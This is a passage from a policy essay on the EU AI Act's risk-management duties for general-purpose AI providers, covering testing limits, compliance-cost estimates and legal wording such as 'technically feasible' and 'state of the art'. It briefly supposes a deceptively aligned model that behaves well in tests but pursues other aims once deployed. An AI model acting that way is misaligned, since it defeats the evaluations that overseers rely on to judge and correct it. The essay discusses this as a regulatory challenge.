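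OpenAI writes and applies these rules itself. Under its 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can reject. In November, the company began selling GPT-6.2 Astra although it had rated the model's cyber capability Critical. It added tighter safeguards and vetted customers who wanted broader access. That may have been sensible, but outsiders have little basis for judging whether the remaining risk was low enough.

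### Running tests and guaranteeing results

A law should separate two duties that are both called "technically difficult". Providers can meet the first, which is to run the best available tests, act on the results and record what they did. Large providers already do much of this, and the experiments above show that some of the tests are informative. Marlow could not build its own Zero Energy, but it could use public benchmarks and hire an outside evaluator for the risks its model plausibly poses.

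No provider can now meet a duty to guarantee that the risk is low, partly for statistical reasons. If the hospital tests the model on 3,000 doctors' notes and finds no serious errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At 200,000 notes a year, that would still allow up to 200 serious errors a year. To show that the model makes fewer than one a year, the hospital would need to test about 600,000 notes, or three years' worth, and find no serious errors.

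Even that calculation assumes that future notes resemble the test notes. Attackers look for unusual inputs, and a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in tests but pursues other aims in use, would pass no matter how many tests the provider ran. Spelda and Stritecky compare the problem with ordinary software, where the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially. A program with only 40 yes-or-no branches can have about a trillion paths. Testers can sample these paths but must make assumptions about the rest.

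Safety cases also have this problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" but says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, partly because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

Article 9 requires residual risk to be acceptable, which could mean either that a provider may rely on a reasoned judgement from the best available evidence or that it must prove serious harm is very unlikely. A provider can comply with the first requirement. Under the second, the American objection succeeds for the most capable models, and perhaps for many ordinary ones.

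### If a risk cannot be measured

The US government treated technical difficulty as a reason to ask less of providers, but it could also justify stricter duties. A company that cannot tell how dangerous its product is has a weaker case for selling it, and people who never agreed to the risk should not have to suffer for the company's ignorance. Medicine regulators similarly require evidence before a drug goes on sale.

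The estimate of scam losses lends this argument some support. If Marlow considers its low and high totals, €500 and €500,000, equally likely, the average is €250,250. Even with this uncertainty, the expected harm is far above the geometric mean of about €16,000, because the high total accounts for nearly all of the average. Lighter duties for unmeasured risks would also reward providers for not measuring them.

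OpenAI now supports rules of this kind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each agreed limit. The proposal does not specify the limits or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to establish safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities grow. A large provider may have commercial reasons to want rules that also bind its rivals, but OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with the idea that providers cannot manage risk.

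The argument has limits, though, because people can imagine a disaster for almost any product, and a regulator that cannot measure the risk also cannot say when a provider has done enough. If the law demanded proof of safety, providers might produce paperwork that only looked like proof. Spelda and Stritecky think something like this already happens, because companies' testing routines make their safety claims acceptable even though the tests cannot support the guarantees the companies promise.

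The case for stricter duties is therefore strongest where there is evidence of a dangerous capability and the harm would be severe or irreversible. After Zero Energy, a provider with a similar model can hardly cite uncertainty about real networks to justify publishing the weights without further work. It should have to test the model without safeguards, delay the release or restrict access. Marlow's much weaker model may call for far less, even though Marlow cannot measure all of its risks either.

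Good evidence may also go out of date. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. If he is right, a provider that passed every test this year would still have to start again with its next model, and the same tests might no longer be good enough.

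## What compliance costs

Testing every new model costs money. The US government's complaint began with the words "very burdensome" but did not include a cost estimate. Estimates by others range from less than 0.1% of a model's cost to 17% of an AI system's value, mostly because they count different things.

### How to price a duty

An estimate usually starts with a list of tasks. The estimator multiplies the hours each task takes by an hourly wage, then adds purchases such as software, security tests and outside reviewers. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, used this method, the Standard Cost Model, for the European Commission before it proposed the AI Act. They imagined an AI system worth €170,000 and priced five sets of requirements for it. Their sum for human oversight was:

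27 hours × €32 + €500 for software + €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's year = €7,764

All five sets took 343 hours of work, which cost €10,977. Data, security testing and extra staff cost another €18,300, bringing the total to €29,277 a year, or about 17% of the system's value.

Some of that money isn't an extra cost of the law. A company that sells software to hospitals would test it anyway, so estimators should subtract the cost of this "business as usual" work. Renda and colleagues did not know what each company already did, so they assumed, as a rough guess, that industries that handle more data were better prepared.

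One could try to estimate business as usual for general-purpose models from what companies publish. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matches safety measures in a draft of the Code to passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a company already tests its models for dangerous capabilities, a law that requires those tests mostly adds record-keeping and outside review. But the law also prevents the company from dropping tests it once ran voluntarily when money is short or a rival is ahead, so it may cost the company more later than it does today.

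Delay is harder to price, and the best-known estimates leave it out. Suppose Marlow earns €3 million a month from a model and replaces it after a year. If testing delays the release by two months and the replacement still arrives on time, Marlow loses €6 million, which would pay for a large testing team. If the tests run while engineers are still finishing the product, Marlow loses nothing.

### The €31 billion figure

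In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Haataja and Bryson call a "high-profile US lobbyist", said the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. Its analyst Mueller added in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. A business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. According to ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), the analysis left out some losses the Center could not quantify, such as founders moving abroad.

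Mueller had taken his numbers from the study by Renda and colleagues, which the Brussels think tank CEPS led. In September 2021, CEPS called his result "grossly exaggerated" in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* and guessed that he had applied the 17% to all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The guess looks right, because the study's highest annual totals for those years add up to €31.3 billion. Those totals assume that every AI system in the EU is subject to the duties and that no company already does any of the required work.

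CEPS assumed that the main duties would apply to about 10% of systems, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. The total of the study's annual figures depends on this share.

| Assumption | Cost over five years, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system owes the duties, and companies start from nothing | €13.6–31.3 billion |
| Every AI system owes the duties, minus work companies already do | €10.4–24.2 billion |
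| One system in ten owes the duties, minus work companies already do | €1.0–2.4 billion |

The €400,000 figure is easier to defend. CEPS thought Mueller had added €330,000, CEPS's own top estimate for setting up a quality management system (written procedures for how a company designs, tests and documents its products), to €71,400 for a year's maintenance. Mueller said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that he had counted the system because it is expensive to set up. Commission staff replied that counting it would be "misleading", since most companies that make AI already have one, and a Commission official called the €400,000 claim false, according to Tech Monitor.

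But the Act does require a quality management system, and a start-up with its first high-risk product may not have one. For that company, several hundred thousand euros is a reasonable upper estimate, and CEPS agreed that the cost matters for small firms. However, the company pays the set-up cost only once, no matter how many products it sells. No similar argument supports the €31 billion estimate.

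People kept citing both figures after the dispute. In November 2023, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) asked lawmakers in a letter not to regulate foundation models (large general-purpose models) "out of existence", citing costs of "well over €300,000" per product for a firm of 50 people. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still gave €400,000 and 17% as upper estimates.

Neither figure measures what a duty on general-purpose models would cost. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would apply only to products sold to end users, so a company in Marlow's position had no duties in their model. They also left out the cost of setting up and running the risk management system that Article 9 requires. In late 2022 Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues pointed out this omission in *The AI Act* and noted that the study predated the Commission's proposal. They left the same cost out of their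 own estimate to keep the results comparable. The best-known cost figures in the debate therefore exclude the duty that the US government called burdensome.

Pellegrino and colleagues also estimated the cost of the other duties in several ways for the same imaginary software company, which has 150 employees and €23 million in revenue. Scaling the cost to the company's AI sales, as the 2021 study did, gave €4 million and the work of 71 people, nearly half the staff. Scaling it to research and development spending gave €611,000. Counting the tasks and software the company would actually need gave €301,000 and the work of fewer than three people.

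### An estimate for general-purpose models

A proportional method gives even stranger results for a large model, because testing a model that cost a hundred times as much does not take a hundred times as many people. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, which the nonprofit The Future Society published in December 2023, just before the final negotiations on the Act, counted tasks instead. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the Parliament's position, the strictest version then under discussion.

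It began with how much companies had invested. For GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, it assumed 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, or about €289 million. It added €124 million for networking and other hardware, €41 million for a year's salaries and €2 million for electricity, for a total of about €457 million. It identified two private-sector models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and eight more above 10²⁴, from six companies.

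The compliance work was much cheaper. These figures are in millions of euros, and some of the amounts follow from its stated assumptions.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 61 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | 234 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | 457 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22% |
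| 10²⁶ | 1,993 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.07% |

The Future Society assumed that internal tests on the smallest of these models would require five extra people for three months at San Francisco salaries: three operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year and two specialist testers on €425,000. It assumed the work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute.

An outside evaluation took ten expert-days a month at $3,000 a day, plus €30,000 in fees and the time of the provider's staff who helped. One month of evaluation cost about €92,000. The Future Society expected 10% of models at 10²⁴ FLOP to fail and need a second evaluation, rising to 75% for a model like GPT-4 and 90% at 10²⁶. The expected cost for GPT-4 was therefore €92,000 × 1.75, or €161,000.

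This calculation assumes that the second evaluation always succeeds, and it includes no money for repairing the model between the two. This omission is serious because, if three-quarters of models like GPT-4 fail, repair is a normal part of compliance and could easily cost more than both evaluations.

The Future Society also counted only the cost of work beyond what leading companies already did, so a provider without its own testers would pay more than the estimate. It took documentation and quality-management costs from the Commission's 2021 figures for a single high-risk system. It called its estimates "back-of-the-envelope" and used them to recommend stricter rules, so its interest was the opposite of the Center for Data Innovation's.

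The investment figure is as questionable as the cost estimates. It includes the full purchase price of the chips, although the company can use them again for the next model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-4's training run cost $41 million, or about €38 million. The same €1 million of compliance work is 2.7% of that amount, compared with 0.22% of the investment figure. But the training-run estimate is too low a measure of the investment, because it leaves out salaries and failed experiments.

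If The Future Society underestimated the compliance work by a factor of ten, compliance would still cost only about 2% of the investment for GPT-4, but nearly 14% for a model at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its description of the costs as "negligible" is therefore fairly safe for the largest models but much less so for the smallest in its table.

### Newer figures

Some of the work has become cheaper since 2023. At $168 each, the cost of a median successful attack, twelve runs by GPT-6.2 Astra against the Zero Energy network would cost about $2,000. Building such a test accounts for most of the expense, but a public institute or outside evaluator can reuse it on many models. Repairs can also be cheap, at least for well-understood failures like those Chen and colleagues studied.

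Other costs grow with use. OpenAI's monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, an expense that continues for as long as the monitoring runs. Few figures are available for the cost of compliance staff or of releases that the AI Act has delayed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 under its own standards, so the cost of that decision should not be counted as a cost of complying with the Act.

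The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) calculated that its proposed AI Omnibus would save between €297 million and €433 million a year. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) put the savings from the whole digital package at up to €5 billion by 2029. None of the AI savings came from the duties of GPAI model providers. About €223 million came from replacing companies' duty to train their staff in AI, a figure based on 222,750 companies each saving an assumed €1,000.

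Most of the rest came from postponing the rules for high-risk systems until technical standards were ready. The Commission had surveyed companies that signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to prepare for the Act early, and concluded that complying without standards would cost 34% more, adding between €68 million and €204 million a year.

The 34% average is uncertain because it matches a calculation that counts the 40% of companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without those companies, the average would be about 57% and the saving between €113 million and €340 million. The survey's percentages are also consistent with a sample of as few as fifteen companies. The Commission said it had "no reliable evidence or estimate" of compliance costs for measures outside its calculation.

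Still, the companies were probably right that unclear rules are expensive. In another consultation in 2025, 52 AI developers named uncertainty about the Act's scope and rules as the major obstacle to compliance. A company that doesn't know what a regulator will accept may pay for legal advice and for tests it turns out not to need. Lawmakers can reduce these costs by clarifying the rules, without giving up any safety.

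### Who can afford a fixed cost

Hacker and colleagues thought that the Council's 2022 text would harm competition. They believed that only "large, deep-pocketed players" such as Google, Meta, and Microsoft with OpenAI could have afforded to comply, and that open-source developers and many smaller firms could not. One of their examples is the image generator Stable Diffusion, which began as a research project at a university in Munich. The draft exempted scientific research, but probably not a model that researchers had released to the public. Hacker and colleagues add that earlier research found that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had a similar effect on competition.

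The arithmetic behind their argument is simple. Suppose that complying costs €5 million for any model, whatever its size.

| Cost of the model | €5 million as a share |
|---|---|
| €2 billion | 0.25% |
| €500 million | 1% |
| €20 million | 25% |
| €2 million | 250% |

The last row isn't far-fetched. Epoch AI's estimate for the training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is $2.1 million.

Whether a duty costs €5 million depends on how its drafters word it. At €200,000 per person-year, Marlow's 26 person-years of work on every listed high-risk use would cost €5.2 million. Covering every official EU language would cost €126 million, while covering the sample of typical tasks would cost about €0.2 million. By The Future Society's method, the investment in Marlow's model is about €157 million, so the same risk-management article could cost Marlow 0.1%, 3% or 80% of that investment. Hacker and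 his co-authors are right about competition if the law requires anything close to the most detailed version.

A company deciding whether to stay in Europe would compare the €5 million with the profit it expects to make there. These percentages would not affect its decision, because the money spent on training is gone whether or not it sells the model in the EU. A large provider that expects €300 million in profit will stay, but a small one that expects €4 million will leave, even if its model was expensive to train. Fixed costs therefore also hurt foreign providers with few European customers, and Europeans may lose access to specialised models that nobody else offers.

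Monitoring is different, because a provider with little traffic has little to monitor. The competition argument applies mainly to testing, documents and quality management.

### Whether thresholds spare small firms

Lawmakers can answer the argument by exempting small companies. Hacker and his co-authors wrote that all developers, "large or small", would face the same duties, but they seem to have overlooked that the drafts exempted small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b. The problem still existed for a company like Marlow, which is too big for the exemption but tiny compared with Google.

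The final Act uses a compute threshold instead, so its heaviest duties fall mainly on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Future Society puts the investment needed for a model of that size at €234 million, of which €5 million is about 2%. A company with a €20 million model is far below the threshold on this measure, and the reply to Hacker and colleagues succeeds.

The argument that compliance costs are small looks weaker if the company rents its chips. If GPT-4's training run cost $41 million for 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 10²⁵ would cost about $20 million, or €18 million. A fixed compliance cost of €5 million is more than a quarter of that. Including The Future Society's figure of €41 million for salaries lowers the share to about 8%, which would still matter to a start-up.

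More models also cross a fixed threshold over time. The Future Society counted two models above 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an Epoch AI count of 30 by early 2025, six of them from the previous two months. The counts may use different methods, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a large difference. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to cross the threshold too, unless the EU raises it. In 2025, several large businesses, especially from outside Europe, asked the Commission to revise it.

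A threshold also gives companies a reason to stop just below it. If Marlow planned to train its next model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it might use 9.9 × 10²⁴ instead to save the €5 million, though the smaller model would be almost as capable and almost as dangerous.

### What the burden has to be compared with

The totals above don't subtract the harm that the rules would prevent, so even an expensive duty can be worth its cost. For example, spending €5 million on testing and safeguards to make a €1 billion disaster less likely is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than half a percentage point, or 1 in 200. Nobody can measure that probability well, but lawmakers can use the calculation to see what they would have to believe to justify the spending.

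The average estimate of pensioners' losses to Marlow's scammer is about €250,000 a year, so a safeguard that halved those losses would be worth about €125,000 a year. That might pay for improving the model's refusals before release, but on its own it would not justify a €5 million programme.

Marlow can't settle this from its own accounts, because Marlow pays for the safeguards while the pensioners bear the losses. A cost that looks excessive to the company may be small for society, which is the usual economic reason for safety laws.

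Relieving the provider also moves some of the cost to its customers. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company would spend €10,733 on the accuracy and robustness of one high-risk system. If thorough testing by Marlow saved each customer with such a system half of that, the total savings would match Marlow's €5 million at about 930 of these customers. With only 50, the savings would be less than €270,000, and it would be cheaper for the customers to do their own tests.

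This comparison assumes that the customers can do the work, but the recruitment agency cannot examine Marlow's training data however much it spends. Hacker and his co-authors say that lawmakers must design customers' duties so that smaller companies can afford to comply. The competition argument also applies to the agency, which has bigger rivals too. Exempting Marlow would help one mid-sized model maker, possibly at the expense of hundreds of smaller firms that build on its model.

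The agency may pay in either case, because Marlow can raise its prices. If Marlow has 10,000 paying customers and passes on the full €5 million equally, each pays an extra €500, including those who only use the model to write birthday invitations.

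## Legal wording for duties that cannot be fully met

The wording of Marlow's risk-management duty affects both its cost and whether Marlow can comply at all. Lawmakers who want a demanding duty but know that no company can perform it perfectly usually add a limiting phrase such as "reasonably foreseeable" or "as far as technically feasible". Each phrase excuses different failures, and companies can abuse any of these phrases.

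### Duties of result and duties of effort

A company with a legal duty to achieve a result breaks the law if it falls short, however hard it tried. If the duty is only to make an effort, the company complies by taking the steps the law requires, even if the outcome is bad. Doctors, for example, normally owe their patients competent treatment but not a cure.

If a law required Marlow to ensure that nobody used its model for fraud, a single scam would put Marlow in breach. The same scam would not prove a breach if the law instead required Marlow to test how well its model writes scam messages and to take appropriate measures before release. An inspector would then ask which tests Marlow had run and what it did about the results.

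Providers can run tests but cannot guarantee results, so the American objection is strong against duties of result but weak against duties of effort. However, the pensioners lose their savings whichever duty the law imposes, and a provider can satisfy a badly written duty of effort by running tests it expects to pass. Regulators also find it easier to check an outcome than to judge how hard a provider tried.

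Article 9 contains both kinds of duty. Searching for risks and testing are duties of effort, while the rule on residual risk looks more like a duty of result. But that rule requires that the risk "is judged to be acceptable", which seems to refer to a judgement the provider makes beforehand. If so, later harm would not automatically mean the provider broke the law, though it might be evidence of a careless judgement.

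### What EU courts treat as impossible

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) ruled on a claim of impossibility in a case about Italian property tax. The European Commission had found that Italy gave some non-commercial bodies an unlawful tax exemption. The Commission accepted that the owners who had wrongly benefited could not be identified from Italian records, so it did not order Italy to recover the money. A private Montessori school that competed with exempt schools successfully challenged the decision not to order recovery.

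The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that "no one is obliged to do the impossible" is a general principle of EU law, but applied it narrowly. Agence Europe's *Commission has not demonstrated that it is impossible to recover an exemption* explains that recovery counts as impossible only if the difficulties are real and no alternative method exists. Missing information alone was not enough. A government that claims impossibility must also give the Commission its reasons, according to Law and Pluralism, a University of Milano-Bicocca site.

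The case concerned an order to a government, so courts may treat a company's duty under the AI Act differently. Still, the Italian argument was much like the American one about "limited visibility". By the same reasoning, if Marlow said that it doesn't know what its customers do, it would also have to show that neither asking them nor testing the model without their help would work.

The principle helps a company more when someone else controls the problem. In a 2016 case, a Hungarian garage had lost the right to call itself an authorised Mercedes repairer, but online advertisements still described it as one. Kluwer Trademark Blog's *Use or not use that is the question* (2016) reports that the court did not hold the garage liable for what independent website operators did without its consent. Only someone with direct or indirect control over the advertisements could stop them.

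The idea comes from Roman law, which excused people only from duties that nobody could perform. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Impossibility, Initial*, a seller who had sold something that belonged to another person was still bound by the sale. A modern equivalent would be a provider that has no cyber experts on staff and so cannot run a hacking test itself, but can pay an outside evaluator to run one.

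### What each phrase excuses

Under Article 9, the provider is the first to apply the limiting phrases. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, note that providers would by default certify their own compliance. National authorities can check compliance afterwards, and courts make the final decision. The article does not specify who must prove that a risk was unforeseeable or a repair infeasible, but it requires providers to document their risk management, so a firm without these records will struggle to defend itself.

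"Reasonably foreseeable" excuses a provider for missing a risk that a careful search would also have missed. The provider needs to show how it searched, and a dated record protects an honest firm because regulators often examine the search after someone has been hurt, when the danger seems obvious. A firm should not be able to excuse itself by searching very little and then saying it foresaw very little, because "reasonably" refers to what a careful provider would have found. In 2022 the Council wanted to cover only the risks "most likely to occur", which would have let a firm ignore an unlikely disaster. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this wording was perhaps too narrow.

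"As far as technically feasible" excuses a provider from design changes that no existing method allows. The provider should be able to explain what it tried and why that didn't work. A provider could abuse the phrase by calling a change infeasible when nobody at the company has attempted it. But in Article 9 the phrase applies only to design. If the provider cannot eliminate a risk through design, it must still add controls where appropriate and inform deployers, and the remaining risk must be acceptable before the product can be sold.

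The term "state of the art" excuses providers from having to use methods that are still experimental. In a draft request to standards bodies, the Commission defined it as a "developed stage of technical capability" based on consolidated findings. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this so vague that it is circular, because it is unclear whether standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. For medical devices, the term seems to mean something like current good practice in the industry. On that reading, a provider can defend a weak method by showing that its rivals use it too. This is a poor defence for AI, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence that risk-management practices work in the real world.

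A duty to take "proportionate" measures excuses providers from measures that are too burdensome for what they achieve. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that under EU law a proportionate measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test, for example, is suitable if it gives useful information about the risk, necessary if no less burdensome test would be as informative, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Regulators have some discretion in applying these conditions to complex technical questions.

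The provider usually supplies the cost figures, so it can exaggerate them. It could also keep its safety team small and then claim that it lacks capacity. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against the provider's size, but also consider how far its constraints are "self-inflicted". Several of them work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

The term "acceptable residual risk" allows some risk of harm to remain after the provider has taken its measures. Deciding how much is acceptable is a value judgement, and the provider makes it first, despite having an obvious interest in the answer. *The European Union’s AI Act*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, criticises the Act for delegating critical tasks of this kind to providers "without adequate oversight". A provider could, for instance, look at its test results and then choose a limit that its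 product meets. Article 9(8) makes this harder by requiring "prior defined" metrics and thresholds, but the provider still chooses them.

### The dispute over Article 9

The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this unworkable, because a provider can always add one more safeguard and the proposal set no stopping point. They based this view on the EU's experience with a similar rule for medical devices.

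The medical device regulation defines "as far as possible" to mean without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. The AI proposal copied the phrase but omitted the definition. In 2010, the Commission objected to an international standard that let device makers consider cost. A revised version for Europe then required them to reduce every risk as far as possible, regardless of "economic considerations".

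The bodies that certify devices complained that manufacturers no longer knew when they could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to keep considering cost but to put the analysis in a separate document. Firms still weighed cost under the strict wording, which gave them an incentive to hide their reasoning from inspectors.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the Parliament's 2023 amendments, which relied more on reasonableness. In negligence law, a court considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent many deaths but make driving too slow to be useful for most trips. This reasoning can also count against a provider, because a system with little benefit may be unacceptable even after the provider has done everything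 feasible to make it safe.

The final text, on the European Commission's website, combines parts of the different versions.

| Question | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks must the provider identify? | Known and foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| How far must design reduce them? | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
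| When is the remaining risk low enough? | When "judged acceptable" | When "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | When "judged to be acceptable" |
| Does the provider weigh measures against the system's benefits? | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Do outsiders help to judge the risk? | Not mentioned | Experts and stakeholders, "when relevant" | Not mentioned |

The final Act also includes a limit from the Council's version. Under Article 9(3), the whole article covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Paragraph 3 determines which risks the provider must address, and paragraph 5 determines how far it must reduce them.

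These paragraphs can conflict. Suppose a hiring tool sometimes rejects good candidates for reasons that nobody can discover, and warning recruiters does not help. Under paragraph 5 alone, the firm might have to conclude that the risk is unacceptable and withdraw the tool. Read literally, paragraph 3 would exclude the same risk from the article because the firm cannot reasonably reduce it, so the risks that are hardest to control would get the least attention.

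Paragraph 3 is better read as excluding risks outside the provider's influence, such as a manager ignoring the ranking and hiring a relative. A regulator could add that removing a function is also a design choice. If the firm can stop the tool from rejecting applicants automatically, it can reduce the risk without knowing why the errors occur.

The Act does not settle whether providers may consider cost. A provider could cite the word "reasonably" in paragraph 3 and the requirement that its measures be "appropriate and targeted". A regulator could reply that "technically feasible" does not refer to money and that the negotiators left out the Parliament's wording on benefits. While this is uncertain, lawyers may again advise firms to keep the cost analysis in a separate document.

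### As low as reasonably practicable

Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest requiring providers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a compromise that safety engineers already use. Under this standard, a provider must take a precaution unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In some fields, the greater the risk, the more disproportionate the burden must be to justify omitting the precaution.

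Suppose Marlow owed this duty for scam messages and a regulator treated a cost of more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate. (All the figures are invented.)

| Measure | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | As far as possible | Ordinary cost-benefit test | As low as reasonably practicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse obvious scam requests | €50,000 | €125,000 | Required | Required | Required |
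| Retrain it every month on new kinds of scam | €300,000 | €150,000 | Required | Not required | Required |
| Check all the training text by hand | €40 million | €200,000 | Required | Not required | Not required |

"As far as technically feasible" would also require all three measures if a court ignored their cost, since Marlow could carry out each of them. Under the compromise, Marlow has to spend more than an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify, but it can stop before it spends €40 million to save €200,000. The regulator still has to choose the multiple. Someone also has to estimate the losses, and an estimate for scams could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so the rule works best for common harms with good records.

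### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives the largest online platforms and search engines a similar task. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year (Palumbo, 2025, *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*). Article 35 requires them to adopt measures against the risks they find. Independent auditors check the work every year, and the Commission supervises it.

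The duty is mainly to make an effort, so a platform does not break the law merely because a false story spreads on it. Article 35 requires measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The AI Act's corresponding rule for the most capable models (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", without those adjectives. The AI Act's wording therefore gives providers fewer excuses, but the difference may be small in practice because proportionality binds EU regulators even if an article does not mention it. The AI Act also does not require a yearly outside audit.

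The largest platforms published their first risk reports and audits in November 2024. This is decent evidence that big companies can perform a duty like this, but much weaker evidence that the duty makes anyone safer, since a company can publish a thorough report and change very little.

Palumbo raises a different concern, that both laws may delegate more than the legislature lawfully can. They protect interests that the legislature left undefined, such as "society as a whole", and let companies and the Commission decide how much harm to these interests is too much, although EU case law reserves political choices for the legislature. Carey (2025) similarly argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it.

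Flexible wording makes a duty easier to perform, but it leaves more of the political decisions to whoever interprets it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, as saying that many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. The legislature could leave fewer political decisions to interpreters by setting a few limits itself, such as a rule that no provider may release a model with a specified capability without an outside review.

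### Who determines the state of the art

The Code of Practice requires providers of the most capable models to use state-of-the-art methods for several tasks, including testing the model and working out how it could cause harm. It defines the state of the art as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology". This seems more demanding than the Commission's definition for standards bodies, which does not necessarily include experimental work. But neither the Code nor the Act explains how to decide which methods qualify.

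In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for deciding what counts as state of the art. They argue that the wider community of experts should validate methods and that providers' own practice should not settle the question. According to The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026), anyone, including a university or a civil society group, could then advance the state of the art if their evidence was robust, for example because other researchers had reviewed or reproduced it.

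A method would have to meet three criteria:

- Availability: providers can adopt it now, although its inventor may withhold details that would create a security risk.
- Proportionality: it offers the best balance of effectiveness and burden, with more demanding measures justified where risks are high or uncertain.
- Verifiability: independent experts can examine the claims and reproduce any test results.

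The procedure starts with monitoring for gaps in existing methods, such as those exposed by a new risk. Researchers or companies develop a method to fill a gap and send their evidence to the AI Office. The AI Office decides whether the method meets the criteria, if necessary with help from the scientific panel that advises it on general-purpose AI, and announces the result. The memo also recommends guidance on how to measure effectiveness, secure channels for submitting evidence, regular input from existing expert networks, and a register of current methods that restricts access to sensitive details.

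Suppose a university develops a filter that recognises mass-produced scams without storing customers' messages. Marlow could ignore the filter if "state of the art" meant industry practice and no provider had adopted it. Under the proposal, the AI Office would ask whether Marlow could install it, whether the benefit justified the burden, and whether other researchers had confirmed that it works.

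This is better than letting providers set their own standard, but the AI Office would need enough experts to judge the submissions quickly. Tests can go out of date as fast as Zero Energy did, so a register that took a year to update would list some that were already obsolete for the newest models.

Existing practice is still a sensible starting point. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the safety measures it examined. This suggests that the measures are available, but not that they work.

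### When a feasibility clause rewards inaction

A company that only has to use feasible methods has a reason not to make new ones feasible. Suppose five providers, including Marlow, could each develop a better scam detector for €2 million. Once one exists, the law requires all five to run it, which costs each of them €1 million a year. The company that develops it would pay €3 million in the first year and €1 million every year after that. If nobody develops it, all five can truthfully say that the state of the art does not include such a detector, and this can happen without any agreement among them.

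A standard based on industry practice can also weaken. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point to Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted and review products faster, so that OpenAI would not outcompete it. If the other large companies do the same, regulators will judge them all by a lower standard.

The best remedy is probably to keep permission to sell a model separate from whether a safeguard is feasible. If Marlow cannot release a model until the remaining risk is acceptable, it loses money while no adequate safeguard exists, and so has a reason to develop one. Article 9(5) can work this way if nobody uses Article 9(3) to exclude the risks that are hardest to reduce. The remedy also requires someone outside the company who is willing to say that a risk is too high.

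Regulators can also consider what the whole field can do rather than what one company can do. The proposal by Eder and her co-authors would help, because a provider gains nothing by neglecting a method that a university may develop anyway. Governments could pay for some of this work, as Britain does with its test networks, so that no single company bears the cost of a tool every company will have to use.

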